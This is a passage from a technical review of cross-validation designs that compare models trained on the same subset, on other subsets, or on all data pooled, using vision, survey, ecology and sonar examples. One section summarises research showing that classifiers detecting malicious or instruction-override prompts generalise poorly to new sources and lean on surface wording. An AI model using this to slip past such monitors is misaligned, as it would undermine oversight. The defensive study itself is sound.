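Differences in difficulty between collections can make the drop for a single collection misleading. They cancel out when scores are averaged over all six collections, because each collection serves as test data equally often in the same-collection and other-collection averages. The average score for cars fell from 53.4 to 27.5, which is good evidence that training on another collection was much less useful than training on the same one.

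Unlike SOAK, the grid has no All models, and each of its Other models learned from a single collection instead of all the others together.

Torralba and Efros also expressed the gap as a number of training examples. They plotted the score on one collection against the number of training images, with one curve for local images and one for images from elsewhere, and measured the horizontal distance between the curves. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 PASCAL examples. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. A number of examples is often more helpful than a difference in scores, because someone planning to collect data can compare it with the cost of local labels.

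### Leaving out one domain

In later work on domain generalisation, researchers looked for training methods that work on subsets (called domains) absent from the training data. They still tested on a left-out subset but usually omitted the Same model.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods for generalizing to new domains on seven image data sets. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. With careful tuning, ordinary training on the pooled domains did as well as methods designed for the problem. On one data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, while the best earlier result they found was 84.5%.

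All of these are Other models, and each is compared with another Other model, trained by a different method and tested on the same domain. This comparison is enough to rank the methods, because a hard domain is equally hard for all of them, but not to judge how well any of them transferred. VLCS, another of the seven data sets, combines images from Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL, all of which Torralba and Efros had used. When each collection was left out of training in turn, ordinary training got 97.6% on Caltech-101 and 63.3% on LabelMe. Caltech-101 had been one of the easiest collections in 2011, so much of this difference could come from the images themselves. Training a Same model for each collection would show how much.

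Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used the design for tuning. In one of their three methods for choosing settings, they leave out each training domain in turn, average the accuracy over the left-out domains, and retrain on all the training domains with the best settings. This inner loop selects settings that work on unfamiliar domains, provided that the test domain is of the same kind as the training domains. In another method, they set aside some rows from every training domain, which selects settings that work on familiar domains.

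Their third option chooses settings using labelled rows from the test domain. They don't accept this as a valid benchmark result, and they limited it to 20 tries per method. They point out that with unlimited access, someone could train on the test domain. That would produce a Same model, which would be an unfair competitor in their comparison but would have been informative as a reference.

### The in-distribution baselines in WILDS

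Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued explicitly in *WILDS* for keeping the test data fixed. WILDS is a benchmark of ten data sets with subsets such as hospitals, wildlife cameras and countries. For each data set, they wanted to know how much performance a model loses between its training subsets and the test subsets.

One of their examples is a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training images come from Europe and the test images from other continents. Where farmers plant wheat more densely, the heads overlap and are harder to detect. If the test fields are denser, the model will do worse on them than on European fields, but part of that gap would remain even if it had been trained on the test fields. Comparing its error in the two regions would therefore overstate the effect of the shift.

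Researchers call the reference performance "in-distribution" and the performance on new subsets "out-of-distribution". Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get the in-distribution number:

| Setting | Training rows | Test rows | Equivalent here | Data sets using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test subsets | Test subsets | Same | 0 |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test subsets | Test subsets | All, at a constant training-set size | 4 |
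| Train-to-train | Training subsets | Training subsets | Other model on its own training subsets | 3 |
| Random split | Everything, shuffled | Everything, shuffled | Pooled cross-validation with one split | 1 |
| Average | All subpopulations | All subpopulations | All model, averaged over subsets | 2 |

The cleanest comparison is test-to-test, which trains and tests a model on the test subsets. They never used it because a fair version would need as many training rows from the test subsets as from the training subsets, and the training subsets held most of the data. They used mixed-to-test instead, moving some test-subset rows into the training set and removing an equal number of other rows to keep its size the same. SOAK's All model also trains on rows from the test subset, but it doesn't remove other rows.

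The measured gap can depend heavily on what the error on a held-out subset is compared with. In one data set of microscope images of cells from 51 experimental batches, the task is to identify which gene the experimenters had altered. The model's accuracy was 29.9% on 14 batches absent from training and 35.9% on new images from its training batches, a gap of 6.0 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced 14 of the 33 training batches with half of the images from the test batches. Accuracy on the remaining test images rose to 39.8%, a gap of 9.9 points. They attribute the difference between the two gaps mainly to the mix of cell types. The images from the training batches included slightly more of a type on which accuracy is low, which made the first gap look smaller.

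They acknowledge that the Mixed-to-test model may do worse on the test subsets than a model trained only on them, because it has to fit both sets of subsets. The gap between Other and Same could then be larger than the one they report.

Training subsets can still be a reasonable reference if there are many subsets and the test subsets are chosen at random. The wildlife data come from 323 cameras, which Koh and colleagues describe as randomly split between training and test. Some cameras have harder scenes than others, but the split should leave a similar proportion of these on each side. The score fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on new ones. This argument is much weaker for their tumour data, which come from only five hospitals. Accuracy there fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, and some of that drop could be due to an unusually difficult test hospital.

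The two "average" comparisons measure something different. In one of them, a model that labels online comments as toxic or not had an average accuracy of 92.2% and an accuracy of 56.0% on its worst demographic subset. Every subset was in the training data, so there is no Other model, and the gap of 36.2 points shows how unevenly one All model performs across subsets.

The gaps in WILDS shouldn't be taken as typical, because WILDS selected data sets in which performance dropped a lot. It also examined realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, but left them out of the benchmark.

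Hocking and colleagues equate "in-distribution" with their Same model and "out-of-distribution" with their Other model when they discuss related work in computer vision. WILDS shows that these terms don't always match. To interpret an in-distribution score, a reader needs to know which rows the model learned from and which rows it predicted.

### Classifiers of malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how large the gap between Other and All can be. It studies classifiers that detect prompts asking for harmful content or trying to override a language model's instructions. Developers often train these classifiers on a combination of public data sets and report close to perfect scores from pooled cross-validation. Fomin tested whether such classifiers still work on prompts from a data set left out of training.

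Fomin assembled 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, in this case logistic regression models that take as inputs a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. After merging two closely related data sets, Fomin left out each of the resulting 17 in turn, trained a probe on the other 16, and tested it on the one left out. Fomin compared the results with those from five-fold cross-validation on all the data sets together.

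| Language model | Pooled cross-validation AUROC | AUROC with the source left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, which is more than rounding would explain.)

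Six of the sources have official test splits, but testing on them didn't reveal the problem. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on those splits because its training data included other prompts from the same six sources.

The gap in the table is the difference between the Other and All scores. Both scores cover prompts from all 17 sources, but the All probes, from pooled cross-validation, were also trained on other prompts from the test source. This is the right comparison for Fomin's main claim, that pooled cross-validation overstates how well these classifiers will do on prompts from a new source. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a classifier trained only on the new source would close.

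Some of the drop may also come from how the scores are combined. The left-out AUROC is computed by ranking all the prompts together, although 17 different probes scored them. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even when each probe orders its own prompts well. The probes do seem to differ in this way, since the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 for some sources to 0.73 for another. Pooled cross-validation should have much less of this problem, because its five probes all learn from nearly the same mixture. The effect matters in practice, because a deployed classifier needs a threshold that works on new sources, but it is different from failing to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

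Accuracies for single sources avoid the combined ranking. These are the six with official test splits, using Llama activations:

| Source | Official test split (All) | Source left out (Other) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
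| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Deepset and qualifire have almost the same accuracy when left out of training, so that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. For qualifire, a probe trained on data that includes the source does 18 points better, so most of the error comes from leaving the source out. For deepset, even a probe trained with the source included gets only 80.2%, which suggests that the source is hard.

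These gaps are less exact than they look, because the two columns use different prompts from each source. Deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The measured gap for Deepset is 2.5 points, so the true gap could easily be zero.

### Why most of the sources can't have a Same model

Of the 17 sources, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A Same model for any of these 11 sources would get zero error by giving every prompt the same label, so its error would not show whether a better detector is possible.

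The other six sources contain both classes, so a Same model is possible in principle. Two of them are more than 90% malicious. The remaining four have between 546 and 10,000 prompts each, 30% to 50% of them malicious, and would be the best sources for trying the full Same/Other/All comparison.

It also helps to compare the probe with a baseline that ignores the features. On BIPIA, the larger of the two very unbalanced sources, the Llama probe trained without BIPIA had an accuracy of 63.1%, while calling every prompt malicious would have been right 95.3% of the time. The probe could still be useful, because only someone with labels from BIPIA would know to choose that answer. The most common class in the other 16 sources is "harmless", and always giving that answer on BIPIA would have been right less than 5% of the time.

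Single-class sources also make pooled cross-validation too easy. If every prompt from a source is malicious, a classifier can label them correctly by recognising the source's formatting, without assessing their content. To check whether this explains the whole gap, Fomin looked only at sources with both classes and excluded BIPIA, which is nearly single-class. The average gap on the remaining five was 12.5 accuracy points, so single-class sources don't explain all of it.

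### Source identity as a shortcut

A classifier can use the source as a shortcut only if the inputs reveal it. Torralba and Efros tested this in 2011 by training a classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some collections had different subjects, such as city streets or single objects, which could explain part of this result. But a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

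Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and more varied collections from the internet. A neural network trained on a million images from each of three collections named the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. As a control, they drew several samples at random from one collection and labelled them as different collections. The network could then only memorise its training images, and it failed to do even that as the number of images grew. The success on real collections therefore reflects real differences between them.

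Fomin found the same for prompts. A linear classifier identified each prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 18 sources and 14% for always choosing the largest. The classifier used sparse features, which recode the activations as a long list of mostly zeros. With the raw activations, which Fomin used for the main results, accuracy was 89.1%.

This shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier depends on it. Subsets can be easy to tell apart and still share the pattern that matters for prediction.

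Retraining the probe without each source in turn gives more direct evidence. For each sparse feature, Fomin divided its weight in the probe trained without a source by its weight in the full probe, and took the lowest value over all sources. A low value means that the feature's usefulness depended on one source. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) had a value below one half. On Gemma, the share was 44%. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama share from 14% to 56%.

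However, removing these features didn't help. When Fomin deleted all 14, the average AUROC on sources with both classes changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the source. This lowered average accuracy on left-out sources by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Results for individual sources changed much more. One rose by 21.4 points and another fell by 34.4. The information that identifies a source seems to overlap with the information that identifies a malicious prompt, so deleting one damages the other. None of the seven remedies in the study closed the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause it.

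*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea that such probes learn surface patterns. It reports that methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as probes, and it traces what the probes had learned to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. This makes the shortcut explanation more plausible, though the finding concerns wording in general, not only wording specific to one data set.

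### What limits the malicious-prompt result

Fomin notes that the result depends on which data sets are in the collection. If several were built in a similar way, leaving out one of them is an easy test because similar ones remain in training. This happened with two sources of harmful requests, where average accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when both were left out. If the sources are unlike the prompts a deployed system receives, the estimate could be too high or too low.

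Duplicate prompts also inflate accuracy on a left-out source, because copies of its prompts stay in the training data under another source's name. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another source, all of them harmless, and expects that removing duplicates would widen the gap. SOAK avoids this problem if the analyst treats each set of copies as a group.

For three of the four language models, Fomin chose which activations to use by their accuracy on the left-out sources, which are also the test data. This probably also makes the left-out scores slightly too high and the gaps slightly too small. For the fourth model, Llama, the main results use the final layer, although another layer did half a point better.

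The results also vary widely between language models. Probes flagged 98.9% of the prompts in one all-malicious source when they used Llama activations, but none when they used activations from the smallest Qwen model. A developer can't assume that a source that transfers well for one model will transfer well for another. Fomin also stresses that the test covers existing prompts. An attacker who adapts to the classifier could evade it more often than the results on any of these sources suggest.

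### Facial movements and drone signals

The choice of reference causes a problem in *Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a network to detect action units, which are small facial movements such as raising the upper lip. It used five video data sets and left out each in turn. It compared the model's performance on the left-out data set with its average performance on the data sets it had trained on, so the two results came from different test data.

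For the upper-lip movement, the F1 score fell by 0.472 on average and AUROC by only 0.071. Much of the difference between these two drops probably comes from how common the movement is. It appears in 64.8% of labelled images in one data set and 1.1% in another. Suppose a detector finds 80% of true cases and gives a false alarm on 10% of images without the movement in both data sets. Its F1 score would be 0.86 in the first and 0.15 in the second, because false alarms greatly outnumber true cases when the movement is rare.

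A Same model would be tested on data with the same low frequency, so comparing it with the Other model would remove most of this effect. Hinduja and colleagues list single-data-set baselines as future work. Until then, their AUROC results are the better guide to transfer. These show moderate losses for some movements and almost none for others.

In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) studied classifiers that identify a drone's model from its radio signals. The data consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments. When Shulman split the segments at random between training and test sets, the F1 score for telling two drone models apart was 0.74. When Shulman held out whole recordings instead, the score was 0.46, about what guessing would give.

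The recordings are groups, not subsets, so this isn't another gap between Other and All. Each recording contains a single drone, so a Same model is impossible, and nobody needs to identify more segments from a recording whose drone is already known. The score of 0.74 therefore isn't a target that better training could reach. Shulman shows this with simulated data in which the best possible accuracy on a new recording is about 65%. With eight recordings per class and strong differences between recordings, a classifier scored 99.5% when segments were split randomly and 51.5% when whole recordings were left out.

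For the real data, Shulman gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the score with recordings left out, but calculated it by resampling individual predictions as if they were independent. There were only eight recordings, four of each drone, so the true uncertainty is likely to be much larger.

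## What the comparisons showed on twenty data sets

Hocking and colleagues ran SOAK on twenty classification data sets with two to four subsets each. The smallest has 800 rows and the largest 2,815,744. They used ten folds and, for the main results, a linear model with L1 regularisation. This model gives each input a weight for each class, adds up the weighted inputs and predicts the class with the highest total. The regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In ordinary cross-validation, boosted decision trees had sometimes been more accurate but were always the slowest to train, so Hocking and colleagues chose the linear model as a compromise.

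The subsets are of three kinds:

| Kind of subset | Data sets | Example | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pair | 3 | Handwritten digits and clothing | The less alike the two collections, the worse the transfer |
| Predefined train/test split | 11 | The official training and test images of a benchmark | Similar subsets, because such splits are usually random |
| Time or place | 6 | Four forest fires | Mostly different subsets |

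The All–Same differences divided the data sets into two groups of ten. In nine of the predefined splits and in a survey of children's health, pooling lowered the average error for every test subset, though sometimes by a negligible amount. In the other ten data sets, it never lowered the error. These counts don't estimate how often pooling helps in general, partly because the twenty data sets overlap. Two are versions of the same forest fire data, two of the same Arizona tree data, and four contain the same collection of digits.

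### Digits, sideways digits and clothing

The image pairs are a check on the method, because anyone can see which collections are alike. Hocking and colleagues paired MNIST, a standard benchmark of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, with 70,000 digits from another collection, EMNIST, and with 70,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST. MNIST and FashionMNIST both have ten labels, but learning to recognise digits does not help in recognising clothing. The EMNIST files store the digits sideways compared with MNIST, so the researchers made a third pair by turning them upright.

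These are the differences in error, in percentage points, over the two test subsets of each pair:

| MNIST paired with | Other–Same | All–Same |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 77.5 to 84.7 | 2.6 to 4.6 |
| Sideways digits | 73.2 to 74.7 | 8.2 to 9.1 |
| Upright digits | 36.7 to 38.8 | 3.3 to 5.0 |

The Other–Same differences come out in the expected order. This check is fairly easy, though, because the first two pairs are both close to the worst possible result. Guessing among ten classes of about equal size is wrong about 90% of the time, and the Other models were wrong about 81% of the time on sideways digits. On clothing, they did worse than the featureless baseline, according to Hocking's slides from an earlier run. The check shows that the Other–Same difference responds to large dissimilarities, but it gives little help in interpreting a difference of one or two points.

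The All–Same differences follow a different order. Pooling MNIST with sideways digits did more harm than pooling it with clothing, although clothing has less in common with digits, so the harm from pooling is a poor guide to how different two subsets are. One possible reason is that clothing images fill different pixels from digits, so a linear model can give most clothes low digit scores and still use its other weights to tell digits apart. Sideways digits have the same thin strokes in the same central area as upright digits, so the model may have to use the same pixels as evidence for different classes.

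### A convolutional network on the upright digits

A linear model trained on one collection of upright digits was wrong on 43% to 47% of the other, even though both collections show the digits 0 to 9 in the same orientation. The images differ mainly in how they were prepared. *EMNIST* (2017) describes blurring each digit, cropping the image to the digit, centring the crop in a square frame and adding a two-pixel border. Hocking and colleagues note that this tends to make the digits fill the available space. A linear model has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can fail when the same stroke falls a few pixels further out.

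A convolutional neural network should do better, because it passes small filters over the whole image and can detect a stroke in several positions. Hocking and colleagues trained one with 20 filters of six by six pixels, followed by a layer of 50 hidden units. To decide how long to train, they held back half of the training images, found the number of passes through the data that gave the lowest loss on that half, and retrained from scratch on all the training images.

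With MNIST as the test subset, the results were:

| Algorithm | Same | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 8.5% | 45% to 47% | 11.8% |
| Convolutional network | 1.2% | 7.0% | Slightly below 1.2% |

The Other–Same difference was more than 36 points with the linear model and 5.8 with the network, so most of the linear model's failure to transfer was due to the model itself. The network trained on EMNIST even made fewer mistakes on MNIST than the linear model trained on MNIST.

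Transfer was still incomplete, as the Other network made almost six times as many mistakes as the Same network. Hocking and colleagues call generalisation between the two collections "surprisingly difficult". But adding EMNIST to the MNIST training images lowered the error on MNIST (p = 0.017 in a paired t-test). The error on EMNIST also fell, but by an amount that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

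So EMNIST images can't replace MNIST images for this network, but they are worth adding. Hocking and colleagues reported only the linear results for this pair in their 2024 preprint and added the network for the journal version.

### Official test sets that differ from their training sets

Many benchmark data sets come with an official split into training and test rows so that results are comparable. Hocking and colleagues treated the two parts as subsets and asked whether a model trained on one part predicts the other as well as a model trained on that other part. If the split was random, both models should predict equally well, apart from the effect of training-set size.

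In nine of the eleven benchmarks, including STL10 and waveform, the All model had a lower average error than the Same model on every test subset, 18 in total.

MNIST is one of the nine, although *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting distribution shift, reports that its official split isn't i.i.d. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference is statistically very clear (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the paper's check for harmful shifts classed it as harmless. SOAK also found no harm in practice, as pooling lowered the linear model's error by 0.8 points on the official test images and 0.1 on the training images.

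The exceptions were KMNIST and vowel:

| Data set | Test subset | Rows | Same | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | Official test set | 10,000 | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| KMNIST | Official training set | 60,000 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Vowel | Official test set | 462 | 16.7% | 34.4% |
| Vowel | Official training set | 528 | 30.1% | 32.0% |

The Other models did worse than the Same models by 4.1 to 7.3 points on KMNIST and by 23.5 to 33.9 points on vowel.

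KMNIST contains images of ten characters in an old cursive Japanese script. When the official test set was the test subset, the Other model had a higher test error than the Same model, even though it learned from about 54,000 images and the Same model from about 9,000. This is surprising because *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the official training and test sets came from the same 35 books and concludes that each character has a consistent distribution across the two sets.

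Using the same books doesn't guarantee that. The two sets could still draw on different pages, or contain the books in different proportions. Clanuwat and colleagues explain that many of these characters have several quite different written forms. A linear model would have difficulty if some forms were more common in one set than in the other. Neither paper tests any of these explanations.

Clanuwat and colleagues' results limit how large the difference can be for stronger algorithms. Their best neural network, trained on the official training set, correctly classified 98.83% of the official test set. This is an Other model with an error of 1.2%, and a Same model's error can't be below zero, so the Other–Same difference is at most 1.2 points, compared with at least 4.1 for the linear model.

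In the preprint, Hocking and colleagues concluded that the KMNIST and vowel splits are not i.i.d. and therefore difficult for standard learning algorithms. In the journal version, they say only that results with a linear model suggest the splits may not be i.i.d., which fits the evidence better.

The vowel data set consists of recorded vowel sounds. Its original description says that eight speakers provided the training set and seven others the test set, which explains why the official split is difficult. An Other model has to recognise vowels from speakers who are not in its training data. If the recogniser will have to do this in practice, the official split is a good test despite its difficulty.

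Random folds put recordings of one speaker in both the training and test data, so the Same model's 16.7% error is for new recordings of speakers in its training data. If the folds kept each speaker's recordings together, the Same model too would be tested on speakers absent from its training data, and its advantage might shrink or disappear.

Hocking and colleagues suggest training a separate linear model for each speaker. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every Same model was trained on several speakers. If the recordings were divided equally among the speakers, each would have only 66, spread over 11 vowels.

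### Forest fires

The fire data have 46 measurements for each of 4,827 labelled pixels, from satellite images of four fires. The government of Québec uses maps of burned areas to plan which timber to salvage. These are the linear model's errors, with the fires named by their numbers in the data:

| Fire | Labelled pixels | Same | All | All–Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 | 364 | 3.9% | 10.2% | +6.3 |
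| 329 | 755 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.0 |
| 395 | 1,170 | 2.8% | 8.8% | +6.0 |
| 326 | 2,538 | 4.3% | 4.8% | +0.5 |

Pooling didn't help with any of the fires, and for two of them it more than doubled the error. In the most striking case, fire 306, a model trained on about 330 local pixels did better than one trained on more than 4,000 pixels that included the local ones.

The Other models were 2.4 to 20.6 points worse than the Same models. According to Hocking's slides, they still beat the featureless baseline on every fire except 395. So a model trained on past fires would usually give some useful information about a new one, but labelling a few hundred pixels of the new fire would give a much better map.

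Fire 326 supplies more than half of the pixels, which probably explains why pooling barely raised its error. Hocking and colleagues also analysed a version of the data reduced to 1,491 pixels to even out the classes. In that version, fire 326 makes up less than a third of the data, and pooling raised its error by 4.2 points instead of 0.5. Other things changed too, including the number of local pixels, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which pooling does less harm to a subset that makes up most of the pool.

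These Same errors are among the more trustworthy ones. The labelled pixels in each image are at least 100 metres apart, so the training data are unlikely to contain near-copies of a test pixel.

### Trees in Arizona

With the area around Flagstaff divided into three regions, the Other models did 3.3 to 30.6 points worse than the Same models. Pooling raised the error by 0.4 points in the north-west, 3.2 in the south and 3.4 in the north-east.

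Some of the Same errors look suspiciously low. When Hocking and colleagues divided the southern region into two, the Same models made no mistakes on its 2,929 pixels. *20 classification data sets used in SOAK paper* (2026), the public release of the data, describes files with a subset column, a label and the inputs, but no column for the hand-drawn polygons. The likely cause is therefore leakage, because without that column random folds would put pixels from the same polygon in both the training and test sets.

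This kind of leakage helps the Same and All models, but not the Other model, as long as each polygon lies within one region, so the Other–Same differences for trees are probably too large. Rerunning the comparison with polygons as groups would measure the excess.

Hocking's slides also report that in two of the three regions, the Other model did no better than the featureless baseline. This is evidence of poor transfer that doesn't depend on the Same errors. The comparison involves no local training pixels, so this leakage can't explain the result.

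### Four rivers

The task in the sonar data is to find hard bottom in four Mississippi rivers. The Other models were worse than the Same models by only 0.5 to 4.6 points. These differences are among the smallest for data sets whose subsets come from different places, and they might suggest that the pattern nearly transfers.

The featureless baseline shows why they don't. Hocking's slides give the number of hard and other pixels in each river, from which we can calculate the error of labelling every pixel "not hard":

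| River | Always "not hard" | Same | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouie | 14.7% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Leaf | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| Chickasawhay | 28.5% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Pearl | 31.4% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Even with local training data, the linear model beat this rule only on the Pearl. On the other three rivers, the Same model had almost no advantage over the rule, so there was little advantage for an Other model to lose. The pooled model did worse than the rule on three rivers and barely better on the fourth.

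AUROC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on the threshold a model uses to separate the two classes. The Same models had the highest AUROC on every river, and most of the models scored above 0.5, so the sonar images do contain a usable signal. The Other and All models scored below 0.5 on one river, the Chickasawhay, so the pattern they had learned from the other rivers was partly reversed there.

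With this linear model, a survey of a new river would need labelled pixels from that river. A stronger algorithm might do better, as one did on the digits, but Hocking and colleagues didn't report trying a neural network on the sonar data.

The local advantage may also be somewhat overstated. Each input is an average over a small window around a pixel, so neighbouring pixels have overlapping inputs. Random folds can put one pixel in the training set and its neighbour in the test set.

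### Two years of a survey, and two measures of performance

Of the data sets with subsets in time or place, only the autism data showed no harm from pooling. These data come from the National Survey of Children's Health and cover 18,202 children in 2019 and 27,808 in 2020.

On the 2019 data, pooling the years lowered the error from 2.59% to 2.53%, or about 12 fewer mistakes among the 18,202 children. On the 2020 data, the two errors were the same to four decimal places. Neither difference is statistically significant, so pooling may well have had no effect. Training on the other year (Other) worked nearly as well as training on the same year (Same), with an error between 0.06 percentage points lower and 0.20 points higher.

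This result is still useful because Hocking and colleagues want an interpretable model that identifies which survey questions help predict a diagnosis, and one model for both years is easier to interpret than two. They found no sign that combining the years makes predictions worse.

Only about 3% of the children have a diagnosis, so predicting "no" for every child would be wrong about 3% of the time. Hocking and colleagues suspected that with such unequal classes, the choice between accuracy and AUROC could change the conclusion about whether subsets are alike. They checked this on the seven of the twenty data sets that have two classes. Contrary to their expectation, the Same, Other and All models ranked in the same order under both measures for the vast majority of test subsets.

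Accuracy and AUROC gave similar results, as in the autism survey. On the 2020 data, the Same and All models tied at 97.59% accuracy, while AUROC was 0.9658 for Same and 0.9670 for All. A researcher who only wants to know which training set is best could usually have used either measure.

On the rivers, local training was best by both measures, but only AUROC showed that the Same models had learned something and that the pattern was reversed on the Chickasawhay. Hocking and colleagues recommend AUROC when there are two classes, which seems right.

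### Letting habitats share part of a model

All the pooled models so far fit a single rule to every subset. When the subsets follow partly different patterns, that rule is a compromise, but fitting a separate rule to each subset leaves fewer rows to learn each one from. Agyapong, Beatty and colleagues (2025) tested a method between these two options in *Fused Lasso Improves Accuracy of Co-occurrence Network Inference in Grouped Samples*.

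Each row is a sample of microbes from soil or the human body, and the inputs are counts of microbial taxa, such as species. The task is to predict the abundance of each taxon from the abundances of all the others. The weights in these models form a network that shows which microbes tend to occur together. Each subset contains the samples from one habitat, such as a part of the body, or from one experimental condition.

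Their design, Same-All Cross-validation, is SOAK without the Other models. It can show whether pooling helps, but not how well a model would predict for a habitat with no training samples.

The method they tested, fused lasso, splits the weights for habitat $s$ into a part $\beta^{(0)}$ that all habitats share and a deviation $u^{(s)}$ for that habitat. For a given taxon, it finds the weights that minimise

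$$\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\Big(y_i^{(s)} - x_i^{(s)}\big(\beta^{(0)} + u^{(s)}\big)\Big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\|\beta^{(0)}\|_1 + \sum_{s}\|u^{(s)}\|_1\Big) + \gamma\sum_{s<t} w_{st}\,\|u^{(s)} - u^{(t)}\|_1.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, controlled by $\lambda$, pushes weights towards zero, as in the ordinary L1 penalty. The third, controlled by $\gamma$, penalises differences in weights between habitats. The optional numbers $w_{st}$ can make this penalty stronger for pairs of habitats that should be alike. A very large $\gamma$ forces every habitat to have the same weights, while a smaller one allows differences that the data support strongly enough. Cross-validation sets both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

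Agyapong and colleagues illustrate this with three microbes, A, B and C. The association between A and B is 0.4 in one habitat and 0.8 in another, and the association between B and C is −0.7 in both. An ordinary pooled model gives A and B a weight of 0.6, which is wrong in both habitats. Separate models for each habitat can find 0.4 and 0.8, but with few samples they may also give B and C weights of −0.7 and −0.8, a difference that is only noise. Fused lasso can in principle keep the real difference and remove the false one.

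They compared it with an ordinary L1-regularised linear model on six data sets, after taking equal numbers of samples from each habitat so that no habitat dominated. The table shows how much lower the mean squared error of the pooled fused lasso was, on a logarithmic scale of abundance:

| Data set | Habitats or groups | Reduction compared with separate linear models | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
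| TwinsUK | 16 | About 0.30 | Yes |
| qa10394, HMPv13 and HMPv35 | 16, 71 and 152 | 0.05 to 0.10 | Yes |
| MovingPictures and necromass | 6 and 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 | No |

This comparison changes both the algorithm and the number of training samples, which is larger for the fused lasso. A second comparison, with both algorithms trained on the pooled data, isolates the effect of the algorithm. The fused lasso again had a lower error on all six data sets, but the reductions were at most about 0.10, and only those for TwinsUK, qa10394 and HMPv13 were significant.

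TwinsUK had the largest reduction in both comparisons. About 0.10 of its 0.30 gain over separate models came from the fused lasso, so the ordinary linear model must have gained about 0.20 from pooling alone. TwinsUK has thousands of taxa but an average of only 64 samples per group, so a separate model has very little data to learn from.

The averages also hide differences between taxa. In MovingPictures, which follows two people over time, one taxon was easiest to predict with separate linear models, another with the fused lasso, and a third with the ordinary pooled model. Agyapong and colleagues suggest that microbes with the same ecological role everywhere benefit from simple pooling, while those that respond to their surroundings need a more flexible model. That is plausible, but they chose these three examples from a very large number of taxa, and some such exceptions would occur by chance.

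The fused lasso can choose the weights for a sample only when the sample's habitat is known. For a new habitat, only the shared part, $\beta^{(0)}$, is available, and the study design doesn't test how well that part predicts by itself. The method makes pooling safer when subsets differ, but the study provides no evidence that it improves transfer to a subset without training data.

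## Separating training-set size from differences in pattern

Agyapong and colleagues took equal numbers of samples from each habitat before comparing models. Hocking and colleagues used every row they had, so their Same, Other and All models usually learned from different numbers of rows. Most algorithms make fewer mistakes with more training data, so two models can differ in test error even if the subsets follow the same pattern.

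### When the sign depends on the test subset

STL10, one of the nine benchmarks where pooling helped, consists of pictures of ten kinds of object. Its official training set has 5,000 labelled images and its official test set has 8,000, according to TensorFlow's catalogue of data sets. (Hocking and colleagues give the two sizes the wrong way round in the text of their paper.) CIFAR10, another of the nine, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. These are the differences in error, in percentage points, from Hocking's blog post *soak volcano*:

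| Data set | Test subset | Rows for Same | Rows for Other | Other–Same | All–Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | Official training set | 4,500 | 7,200 | −1.06 | −2.00 |
| STL10 | Official test set | 7,200 | 4,500 | +1.375 | −1.475 |
| CIFAR10 | Official test set | 9,000 | 45,000 | −2.79 | −3.04 |
| CIFAR10 | Official training set | 45,000 | 9,000 | +2.93 | −0.10 |

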